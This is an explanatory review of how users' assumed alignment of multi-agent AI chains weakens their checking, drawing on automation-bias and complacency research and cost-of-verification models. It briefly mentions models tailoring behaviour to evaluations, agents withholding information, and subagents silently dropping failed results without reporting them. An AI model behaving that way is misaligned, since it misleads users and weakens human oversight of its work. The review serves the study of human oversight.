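# How assumed alignment affects users' oversight of multi-agent AI systems

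## What does a user take for granted when handing a task to a chain of agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and pass results to one another. In the common layered design, the user deals only with the orchestrator, an agent that splits the request and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. The subagents therefore get their instructions from another agent rather than from the user. The delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from the user through the orchestrator to the subagents.

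People who act on the result of a chain of agents have some reason to check how it was produced. How much they check depends partly on what they believe about the agents. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, examined such beliefs long before language models existed, mostly in work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control.

### From request to report

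*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems usually work. A central planner reads the request and breaks it into subtasks. It arranges these in a graph, where each node is a subtask with an assigned agent and each edge shows that one subtask needs another's output. The planner then calls on each agent in the order set by the graph. Anything an agent produces before the final result, such as a plan, a search result or a calculation, is an intermediate output. According to the paper, most existing systems give users only the final answer or, at best, a simple list of planned steps.

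Suppose a purchasing manager asks a chain of agents to compare the cost of 10,000 units of a part from five suppliers, A to E. The orchestrator divides the task among three subagents. The first collects unit prices from the websites of A, B and C, the second does the same for D and E, and the third calculates the total costs. Supplier C quotes €9.50, which the first subagent records as $9.50. Supplier E's page doesn't load, and the second subagent returns a price for D without mentioning E. The third subagent multiplies correctly. The orchestrator sorts the costs into a table and recommends C, at $95,000.

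At an exchange rate of $1.10 to the euro, C would cost $104,500. B costs $98,000 and A costs $104,000, so the recommended supplier is the third cheapest of the four in the table. E might be cheaper than all of them. Yet the table has no blank cells or warnings, and nothing on the screen prompts a manager to count the rows and find only four. Both faults are silent defects, errors that produce no visible sign of failure.

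Where could she have looked? Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study that draws on fieldwork with AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, mark four moments at which a user can review the work or step in. Applied to the supplier request, they come out like this:

| Moment | What happens | What the manager could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Before delegation | She writes the request | Whether it names a currency and covers missing prices |
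| Plan | The orchestrator splits the work and writes three instructions | The subtasks and the wording of each instruction |
| Execution | Two subagents read web pages, a third calculates | C's page beside the recorded "$9.50"; the failed page load |
| Output | The orchestrator returns a sorted table | The number of rows; C's own website |

The third row covers several places to look: the instruction each subagent receives, any small plan it forms, and the report it sends back. The euro error is obvious to anyone who sees C's page next to the recorded figure, but it can't be found from the table alone.

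### Trust, reliance and verification

The manager now has a table and an order to place. Everyday talk of "trusting the result" mixes up trust, which is an attitude, with reliance and verification, which are behaviours. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little, defines trust as the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is acting on the system's output, such as by ordering from C. Verification is seeking evidence, beyond the system's own statement, that the output is right, such as by opening C's website to read the price. Asking the orchestrator whether it is sure is not verification, because the answer is only another statement from the same system.

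Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. By the same reasoning, a manager with ten minutes to a deadline may forward a table she only half believes, and a colleague who trusts the system completely may still open C's page out of habit.

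Asking people whether they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for watching whether they check its work. A study by He and colleagues did at least ask about trust and checking separately. Its 13 participants, all frequent users of language models at an industrial research laboratory, on average rated their trust in model responses at 3.62 on a seven-point scale and their verification habits at 5.31. These were insiders describing themselves, so the figures are weak evidence about users in general.

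A second definition of trust, from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor that party. The definition was meant for workplaces, particularly self-directed teams, where trust has to replace supervision because managers cannot practically observe everyone. A manager with three subagents is in a similar position, except that a record of their work may well exist and she may not open it.

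Mayer and colleagues also borrow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. A person trusts when they recognise that things may go wrong and go ahead anyway, but is merely confident when they never consider an alternative, like someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon. Much of what users take for granted about a chain of agents is probably confidence. The purchasing manager, for example, has not considered whether the second subagent will report pages that fail to load, and she may not know that this subagent exists.

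Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that reliability. Lee and See add that trust can apply to a single component or to the system as a whole. The manager could be right to trust the chain's arithmetic but wrong to trust its reading of web pages, though only if she thinks of the two separately.

Complacency and automation bias are two more terms for what goes wrong in users' behaviour. Complacency means monitoring automation less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means using an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself, which leads to two kinds of error. The manager makes an omission error if she overlooks the missing supplier because no warning appeared, and a commission error if she follows the recommendation and orders from C.

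### Competence and purpose

Trust can also rest on different qualities, and Mayer and colleagues name three that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is skill within some domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable, including consistency between words and actions. Each quality can vary independently of the others. In their example, a would-be mentor at work may know the company thoroughly and be scrupulously honest, but a junior employee might still hesitate to confess a mistake to her if she has no particular attachment to him.

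Lee and See adapt the scheme to machines, matching ability with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers meant it for and whether people are using it that way. Matching purpose with benevolence is awkward because software has no obvious goodwill. Lee and See answer that people often do see a machine as well disposed towards them, and that this frequently depends on whether anyone has told them what the designer intended.

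Assumed alignment is the user's untested belief that every agent in the chain pursues the user's goal and reports truthfully on it. This is a working term for this reference, not an established construct with its own measurement scale. The belief that agents pursue the user's goal concerns their purpose, and the belief that they report truthfully concerns their integrity, which Lee and See would classify under process. Neither concerns ability, so a user can hold both beliefs while thinking the agents rather clumsy. A manager who knows that these tools sometimes misread things is prepared for the euro error, but to be prepared for the missing supplier, she would have to doubt that a subagent that fails will report the failure.

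Such a belief might arise without a test, because people can infer one basis of trust from another. Lee and See describe them inferring sound process from good performance, and the designer's good intent from sound process. A run of tidy, correct tables could therefore create a belief about purpose that nobody has examined. Lee and See also report that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. If that holds for agents, a manager who discovers the euro error may treat it as an honest mistake and go on assuming the rest. That finding comes from research on personal relationships, though, so applying it to software is a guess.

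### Experiments that vary an agent's goals

Several experiments, mostly with robots and cars, offer evidence on whether people separate beliefs about goals from beliefs about competence. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018) observed in *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust* that engineering research had tied trust in AI to perceived ability and integrity, and that few researchers had asked about shared values.

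The closest match is an online study of 400 people by Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. Participants chose between letting a drone act on its own and giving up points to take control. The researchers varied the drone's capability and intention independently. The capable drone succeeded in every search in clear weather and 66% of searches in a thunderstorm, while the weak drone succeeded in 66% of searches in clear weather and none in a thunderstorm. Intention meant attitude to risk, with some drones pursuing the largest number of targets and others playing safe. After seeing the outcomes of five searches, participants faced two new tasks without feedback. Mapping required the same capability but had different objectives, while fire-fighting required a new capability but involved the same attitude to risk.

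Participants' estimates of the drone's capability and intention both correlated strongly with their overall trust in it. But overall trust alone did not determine whether they would delegate; they combined it with those separate estimates. Participants who believed that another person was steering the drone reported more trust than those who believed it was a robot, but did not always delegate more. The study provides limited evidence about assumed alignment because Xie and colleagues told participants that the other agent did not necessarily share their objectives. It therefore shows how people use beliefs about intention once someone has raised the subject, whereas a user of a supplier-comparison tool gets no such prompt.

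In *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*, Verberne, Ham and Midden varied only the systems' goals. They had 61 people rank comfort, energy efficiency and speed as driving goals, then read descriptions of cruise-control systems with either the same ranking or the reverse. Systems that shared the reader's goals scored 4.40 for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, against 3.95 for the others. The difference is modest and statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. The participants didn't drive with any of the systems, but the comparison is still relevant because the descriptions changed what they believed about a system's goals without giving them any record of its performance.

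Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tried to hold competence constant in another way. Their 89 participants took advice from five agents before a fictional hostage rescue. Every agent reported the same fact, that there were traces of gunpowder in the building, but expressed different values. Participants' ratings of how similar an agent's values were to their own correlated with trust at 0.46. But the manipulation failed, because participants did not rate the agents built to match their top values as the most similar. The study therefore shows only a correlation, and liking an agent's advice could just as well have produced both ratings.

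In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) had 24 students search 40 sites in a simulated reconnaissance mission. At each site, a software agent advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first, which was safer but slower. One version of the agent learned from each student's choices how they weighed health against time, and adopted those weights. Average trust in it was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.42 and 0.45 for two versions that kept their own weights. Students followed its advice at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the other versions, but their performance did not differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so the adaptive agent mostly recommended what they would have done anyway. The students were not told the agents' goals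 and could judge them only by the advice. Advice that fits one's priorities also looks more competent, so the study cannot separate the belief that an agent shares one's goals from the belief that it is competent. In the accompanying simulation, mismatched goals lowered trust only where threats were common.

Joseph Lyons, a co-author of that chapter, has studied the same separation with security robots. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) crossed a robot's reliability with its stated social intent, and *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (Lyons, Jessup and Vo, 2024) varied a robot's benevolence and its authority to decide in an experiment with 340 people. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) examined trust between simulated agents run on language models. Pairs with more similar values tended to rate each other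 higher on trust. This is suggestive evidence about the models, but the study did not test human users.

### The goal has to survive each hand-off

All the experiments with people put one person in front of one agent or adviser. Someone who hands a task to a chain must also assume that a subagent that serves the orchestrator well will serve them too. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request for its services, human or AI. When a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot consults a specialist medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. By this definition, the second subagent's user is the orchestrator, not the purchasing manager, so the subagent could serve its user faultlessly and still fail her.

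A user who assumes alignment in a chain thus believes both that each agent faithfully pursues the goal it receives and that this goal is still the user's. The manager wanted to choose among five suppliers, but suppose the orchestrator's instruction to the second subagent read "Get current unit prices for D and E from their websites." If E's page will not load, a list containing only D arguably complies. On this reading, no agent misreported anything, and the orchestrator left out the need to know about E when it wrote the instruction. The euro error may have a similar cause. If the orchestrator asked for a number without specifying the currency, part of the fault lies in the hand-off, and only someone who reads the instruction can tell how much.

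Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat this as a version of the principal-agent problem, which economists say arises when someone delegates to a party with different motives. They say most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they note controlled experiments in which models tailored their behaviour to evaluations. Their concern about chains applies even without hidden agendas. Current models comply with any request that doesn't break a safety rule, so when A delegates to B and B to C, a small mismatch of intent can pass through the chain without any agent questioning it. They base this argument on how the systems work and do not measure how often real chains fail in this way.

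Confidence in each hand-off does not justify the same confidence in the whole chain. If each hand-off kept the goal intact 95% of the time, independently of the others, four in a row would keep it intact about 81% of the time. Real hand-offs are seldom independent, since an orchestrator that misreads the request may pass the same misreading to every subagent. Errors can also be corrected as results are returned. An orchestrator that still has the original request can check the four returned prices against the five named suppliers and send the second subagent to try again. In the example it does not, and the manager, who sees only the table, cannot tell whether the orchestrator made this comparison.

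## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

The purchasing manager could find the euro error in a minute by opening supplier C's website, but she may well not bother if her last thirty tables were right, or looked right. Human factors researchers have studied this kind of lapse for decades, often by putting people in a simulated cockpit or control room with automation that works most of the time and counting how many of its failures they miss.

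### Missed failures in the laboratory

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

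*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describes an experiment in which people monitored an automated routine for failures. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose routine alternated in reliability. Some participants in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so steadiness seems to have mattered as well as quality. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency to become complacent, describes another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

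Parasuraman and colleagues also gave some people only the monitoring task. They caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine had been. People could therefore see the malfunctions, and missed them only when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether automation makes people miss events they would otherwise have caught. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed others whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce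 six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right, so checking the instruments would have resolved any doubt.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. In a second experiment with 144 students, participants again followed more than half of the wrong instructions, and working with a partner made no difference.

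The aid still improved students' overall performance. Those who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. The totals don't show those six losses, which were on events that students without the aid almost always got right.

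These students didn't overrate the aid either. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight. Because Skitka's students underrated the aid, overtrust can't explain why they went along with most of its mistakes.

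Students who thought the aid was wrong more often tended to follow fewer of its wrong instructions. The strongest correlation, at 0.66, was between following wrong instructions and feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map. That feeling is different from believing that the aid is accurate. Students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have given answers that explained their behaviour to themselves.

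### Where attention goes

Researchers had studied complacency in monitoring tasks and automation bias with decision aids, and had mostly treated them as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey argued in their 2010 review that both depend heavily on how people divide their attention.

In their account, a person comes to a system with some readiness to watch it less closely, called complacency potential. It grows with the system's reliability and consistency, and also depends on the person's general attitude to technology. Someone with time to spare may still monitor well, but under a heavier load, other tasks tend to draw attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. The person then looks at the raw information less often, or looks without taking it in. While the automation works, this does no harm and frees time for other things, so the habit grows stronger. When the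 automation fails, the habit leads to an omission or commission error. Someone who notices the failure becomes warier and monitors better for a while.

Looking at information without taking it in is harder to guard against than not looking at all. Parasuraman and Manzey cite experiments in which some participants opened every reading they needed to see that a diagnosis was wrong, but accepted it anyway. Anyone reading a log of their clicks would conclude that they had verified the diagnosis. Similarly, a record that the purchasing manager opened C's page would not show that she noticed the euro sign.

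Besides attention, Parasuraman and Manzey mention three other factors in automation bias: people prefer less mental effort, they tend to credit automated aids with better analysis than their own, and they share responsibility with the aid as they would with a colleague. The last factor fits what Skitka's students reported.

Some critics think the word "complacency" explains very little. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have often measured it simply as a missed or late response to a failure. If that is all it means, then saying that complacency caused the miss is circular. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that such terms replace one label with another and are hard to prove wrong.

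Researchers can partly avoid a circular definition of complacency by defining it as reduced monitoring rather than as missed failures, provided they measure the two separately. Parasuraman and Manzey point to eye-tracking studies in which people who missed an automation failure had also looked less at the raw data. These studies show where people looked, but not whether they felt relaxed or careless. A pilot who looks away because she is complacent produces much the same eye-tracking data as one who looks away because she is busy. It is also hard to say how much monitoring is enough, because someone who divides their attention sensibly among three tasks will still miss some failures. The evidence supports using complacency to describe behaviour, but treating it as a state of mind is still largely a guess.

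### Do trained professionals do better?

Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, so these problems are not limited to students with a few minutes' practice and nothing at stake. They also concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency. This fits their account, because training does not enable people to look at two things at once, and professionals who have used a reliable system for years have had longer to learn that checking it turns up nothing. Skitka also mentions a parallel simulator study in which automation bias persisted among pilots even though they flew in crews of two.

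*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, describes a randomised experiment in which a computer suggested categories for mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong on more than half of these cases. The same review mentions clinicians who followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

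The experimenters planted these errors, and readers in a study have no patients waiting, so the percentages may not carry over to a clinic. They are still evidence that automation bias affects more than just undergraduates. Expertise seems to reduce the bias, at least when experts can judge the raw material unaided, but automation can weaken that ability.

### Out of the loop

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate. Typically the operator must watch the system and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes people worse at both.

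Operators who mostly watch an automated process lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and will have to take control in an emergency, when the process is already behaving oddly. Operators also lose knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

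Operators also lose track of what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, they sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm after hours of passive watching must act without that preparation and with very little information.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. People in the 1993 simulator whose only task was monitoring did it well in sessions of that length, but malfunctions were far more frequent than in a real plant, so they were hardly watching a source where very little happened. Making people record the readings does not solve the problem because, as Bainbridge remarked, they can write down numbers without noticing what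 they are.

Her argument about speed is probably the most relevant to software agents. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But people usually install the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, so the operator has no obvious basis for judging.

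Automation can also hide its own failures. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and keep the readings steady, so operators don't see the trend until it is out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The supplier table hides a failure in the same way, because it has no blank row for E.

People who no longer take part in controlling a process notice its faults late and take over badly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* links this problem in pilots to failing vigilance, complacency and mind wandering. The paper also notes that people who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of any failure.

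Bainbridge's paper argues from scattered studies and plant experience and does not measure the size of these effects, but its central claim has lasted well. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of her paper, repeats the point that unskilled human monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for. If the manager used to collect the quotes herself, she might remember that C prices in euros, and $9.50 would look odd to her. A successor who has only received finished tables would have nothing to compare that figure with, however carefully he read.

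### How trust moves after each success and failure

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people who notice a failure become warier. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later had to pick out, from 40 pairs, the picture they had seen before. For each pair they made a choice, saw a recommendation from an automated aid and chose again. The screen then showed whether the final choice was right, and participants rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Two combinations hardly ever occurred. In the other six, trust changed as follows:

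| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation thus lowered trust nearly three times as much as a right one raised it. Based on simple averages of the gains (about 1.6 points) and the losses (4.3 points), trust would hold steady if the aid were right about 73% of the time and rise if it were right more often. This calculation is rough, but the final ratings are consistent with it, averaging 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. Yang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Trust in a pump rose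 slowly over the trials and dropped sharply after each of its two faults.

One reason people become complacent, even though failures weigh so heavily, is that a good system gives them few failures to react to. Another is that they may not notice every failure, whereas Yang and colleagues' participants did because the screen showed them after each trial whether they had been right. A failure that nobody notices has the same effect on trust as a success. For example, the manager may discover the euro error when the invoice arrives, but will probably never discover the missing supplier and so will remember that table as correct.

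People also partly forgive errors that do no harm. Trust in the aid fell 5.0 points among participants who were right at first but switched to a wrong answer on its advice. It fell only 3.7 points among those who were right at first and ignored equally bad advice. A near miss is as informative about a system's reliability as an accident, so people who discount near misses ignore useful evidence. In a chain of agents, a subagent's error that the orchestrator happens to correct would be this kind of near miss, but the user might never learn of it.

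Yang and colleagues measured trust rather than checking, and their participants had little to check against except their own memories. The results therefore offer a more direct explanation of how trust builds than of why people stop checking.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reliable system also gives the people who do check it less to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that opened research on prevalence, the share of cases that contain what a searcher is looking for. People missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence. In a thousand images, that comes to 35 missed targets out of 500 at the higher prevalence and 3 out of 10 at the lower. People miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare, but they are about four times as likely to miss each one.

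Searchers might miss rare targets because they see them less well, or because they become readier to answer that nothing is there. Signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates these explanations by measuring sensitivity (how well someone can tell a target from everything else) and the criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but sensitivity did not reliably change.

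That estimate of the shift is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which is a common sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Even half the shift would be large by the standards of psychology. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise lists trained radiologists and airport security officers among those who show the effect, and describes it as stubborn. Expertise seems to help less here than it did with the mammograms, perhaps because a shift in the criterion has little to do with knowing what a target looks like.

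A newer explanation again concerns attention, which may wander when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who searched 1,420 displays online for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. For a quarter of the displays, participants then reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding how often the T appeared did little to improve how well they explained the misses. Dewis and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that rarity causes misses largely by making minds wander but probably has some direct effect too.

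One of the experiment's results fits this explanation badly. The group with rare targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a T, but not clearly more on displays without one. Searchers can't know which kind of display comes next, so if rare targets made their minds wander, this should have happened on both kinds. Perhaps people who had just spotted a T were more inclined to say that they had been paying attention. If so, some of the reported mind wandering was a result of missing the target rather than the cause of the miss. The experiment did not manipulate mind wandering, so it can't show which explanation is right.

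Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "absent" in experiments where searchers learned after every trial whether they were right, presumably because a long run of correct "absent" answers teaches people how rare the targets are. Some recent experiments without feedback found no low-prevalence effect. A purchasing manager seldom hears whether a table was right, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much rarity alone worsens her search. Her task is also vaguer than that of any of these searchers, who knew they were looking for a T.

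## When is it reasonable not to check?

Most people who missed failures in these experiments were also doing other work. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency, since even an ideal observer would miss some. They considered low monitoring a fault only if it fell below the optimal rate for the task. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how accident investigators use the term, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor system design.

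### The optimal rate

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this test to earlier data from a flight simulation with one automated task among several. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so researchers can compare what participants did with the best they could have done. People with constantly reliable automation incurred higher penalties than others. The best strategy was the same at every level of reliability, so the automation's reliability did not justify the way they monitored it. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made it worse. Judgments like this depend heavily on the penalty that the modellers assign to a missed malfunction.

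People can also look too often. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a fluctuating signal and penalized them for each look and for their errors. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between looks even when these were optimal.

Complacency researchers replied by building tasks for which they knew how much checking a decision required. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes several experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could confirm most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. Opening each reading took a mouse click, so the researchers could count the readings participants had checked. In two earlier studies, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and those who did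 had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly.

This reply sets the standard at complete checking, which may be more than the optimum. In Manzey and colleagues' version of the task, participants also had to record a carbon dioxide value every minute, and someone who had often seen the aid get things right might sensibly skip the fourth reading. The better evidence against Moray and Inagaki comes from the participants who opened the readings and still followed wrong advice. They had already spent the time to check, so a wish to save time cannot explain their error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) also cites a 2017 review that found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading scans, and so were not dividing their attention between tasks.

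### When a check is worth its cost

Moray and Inagaki's point still leaves users needing some way to decide. A simple rule is to check when

chance of a fault × chance that checking finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking.

The chance of a fault is the probability that this output contains an error that matters, given everything the user knows. The chance that checking finds the fault is the probability of catching such an error if the output contains one, and it depends on where and how hard the user looks. The loss avoided is the harm the fault would have done if the user had acted on the output, minus the effort of fixing it. Checking mostly takes the user's time.

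Factories have long used a shorter version of this rule. According to *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, the statistician W. E. Deming proposed dividing the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts exceeds that ratio, the factory should inspect every incoming part, and otherwise it should inspect none. Deming's rule leaves out the chance of finding a fault because it assumes that inspection catches every defect.

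Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a fuller version for a worker who hands a task to an AI system. The worker's gain from putting effort *s* into verification is

(1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × [(*b* + *l*) × *w* − *k*] − *v*(*s*).

Here *a* is the chance that the AI's output is right, *φ*(*s*) the chance that the effort reveals an error, and *v*(*s*) the cost of that effort. The term in square brackets is the loss avoided. A worker who finds an error redoes the task at cost *k* and succeeds with probability *w*. Success brings the benefit *b* and avoids the loss from failure, *l*. Huang and colleagues assume that each additional unit of effort costs more and adds less to the chance of finding an error, so a worker should stop when another minute of checking would cost more than the loss it is expected to avoid.

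### Ten steps, each wrong 2% of the time

Suppose a delegation chain has ten steps, each step goes wrong 2% of the time, and one wrong step makes the whole run faulty. If the errors are independent, all ten steps go right in 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, of runs, so 18.3% of runs are faulty. That share falls to 2% if the errors always occur together, perhaps because every step inherits the same misreading of the request, and rises to 20% if no run contains more than one error. Suppose also that a faulty run costs $500 and that a $30 review catches half of the faulty runs in time to avoid the whole loss.

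| How the errors fall | Runs with a fault | Average saving from review | After paying $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 2% | $5 | −$25 |
| They are independent | 18.3% | $46 | +$16 |
| They never coincide | 20% | $50 | +$20 |

Review is worthwhile only when more than 12% of runs are faulty. If errors are independent, only chains of seven or more steps exceed that rate.

A user who assumes the whole chain is as reliable as a single step estimates a 2% chance of a fault. She expects a review to save $5, which is less than it costs, so she skips it. Given her belief, this is the right decision and doesn't suggest laziness or inattention. But if the errors are independent, skipping the review costs her about $16 per run on average.

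Small differences in skill can also determine whether checking is worthwhile. With independent errors, someone who would catch 34% of faulty runs should review every run, while someone who would catch 32% should review none. Huang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, in which tiny differences in the ability to verify lead unbiased workers to behave very differently.

### How assumed alignment changes the estimate

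Some users already reason roughly this way. In the self-report study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, and about half said they check selectively. A quarter said they decide whether to check based on the expected consequences of an error. One participant also checked more when an answer seemed illogical, which offers little protection against silent defects.

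Assumed alignment mainly lowers users' estimate of how likely a fault is, and has little effect on how they judge its consequences. A user who believes that every agent pursues her goal has only incompetence to worry about, and may ignore the possibility that a subagent follows its instructions perfectly and still fails to achieve what she wanted.

Believing that agents report truthfully can lower the estimate even more. Suppose a user knows that 18.3% of runs contain a fault but believes that the agents flag nine out of ten faulty runs. When a result arrives without a warning, she puts the chance of a fault at about 2.2%. She expects a review to save only about $5.50, so she skips it. If the agents in fact flag nothing, the chance is still 18.3%. Her estimate is then almost the same as that of the user who ignored nine of the ten steps, even though she was right about how often the steps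 fail.

Users who assume alignment may expect faults to be random, but even then a few spot checks may not be a fair test of the rest. In the supplier comparison, the orchestrator recommends the cheapest supplier, so the recommended row is more likely than the others to contain an error that makes the price look low. Spot checks don't help with omissions either. The manager could compare every price in the table with its source and still not notice that supplier E is missing. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent with aims of its own may withhold information, which would make its faults harder to find as well as more likely.

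### Where one check pays most

A user with time for only one check should use it where the rule gives the largest gain. An early step that feeds many others is a good choice, especially the orchestrator's plan. If the errors coincide because of a misread request, a $30 review of the whole run isn't worthwhile, as the first row of the table shows. But reading the plan might cost only $3. If there is a 2% chance of a fault and the user has a 50% chance of spotting it, reading the plan would save $5 on average.

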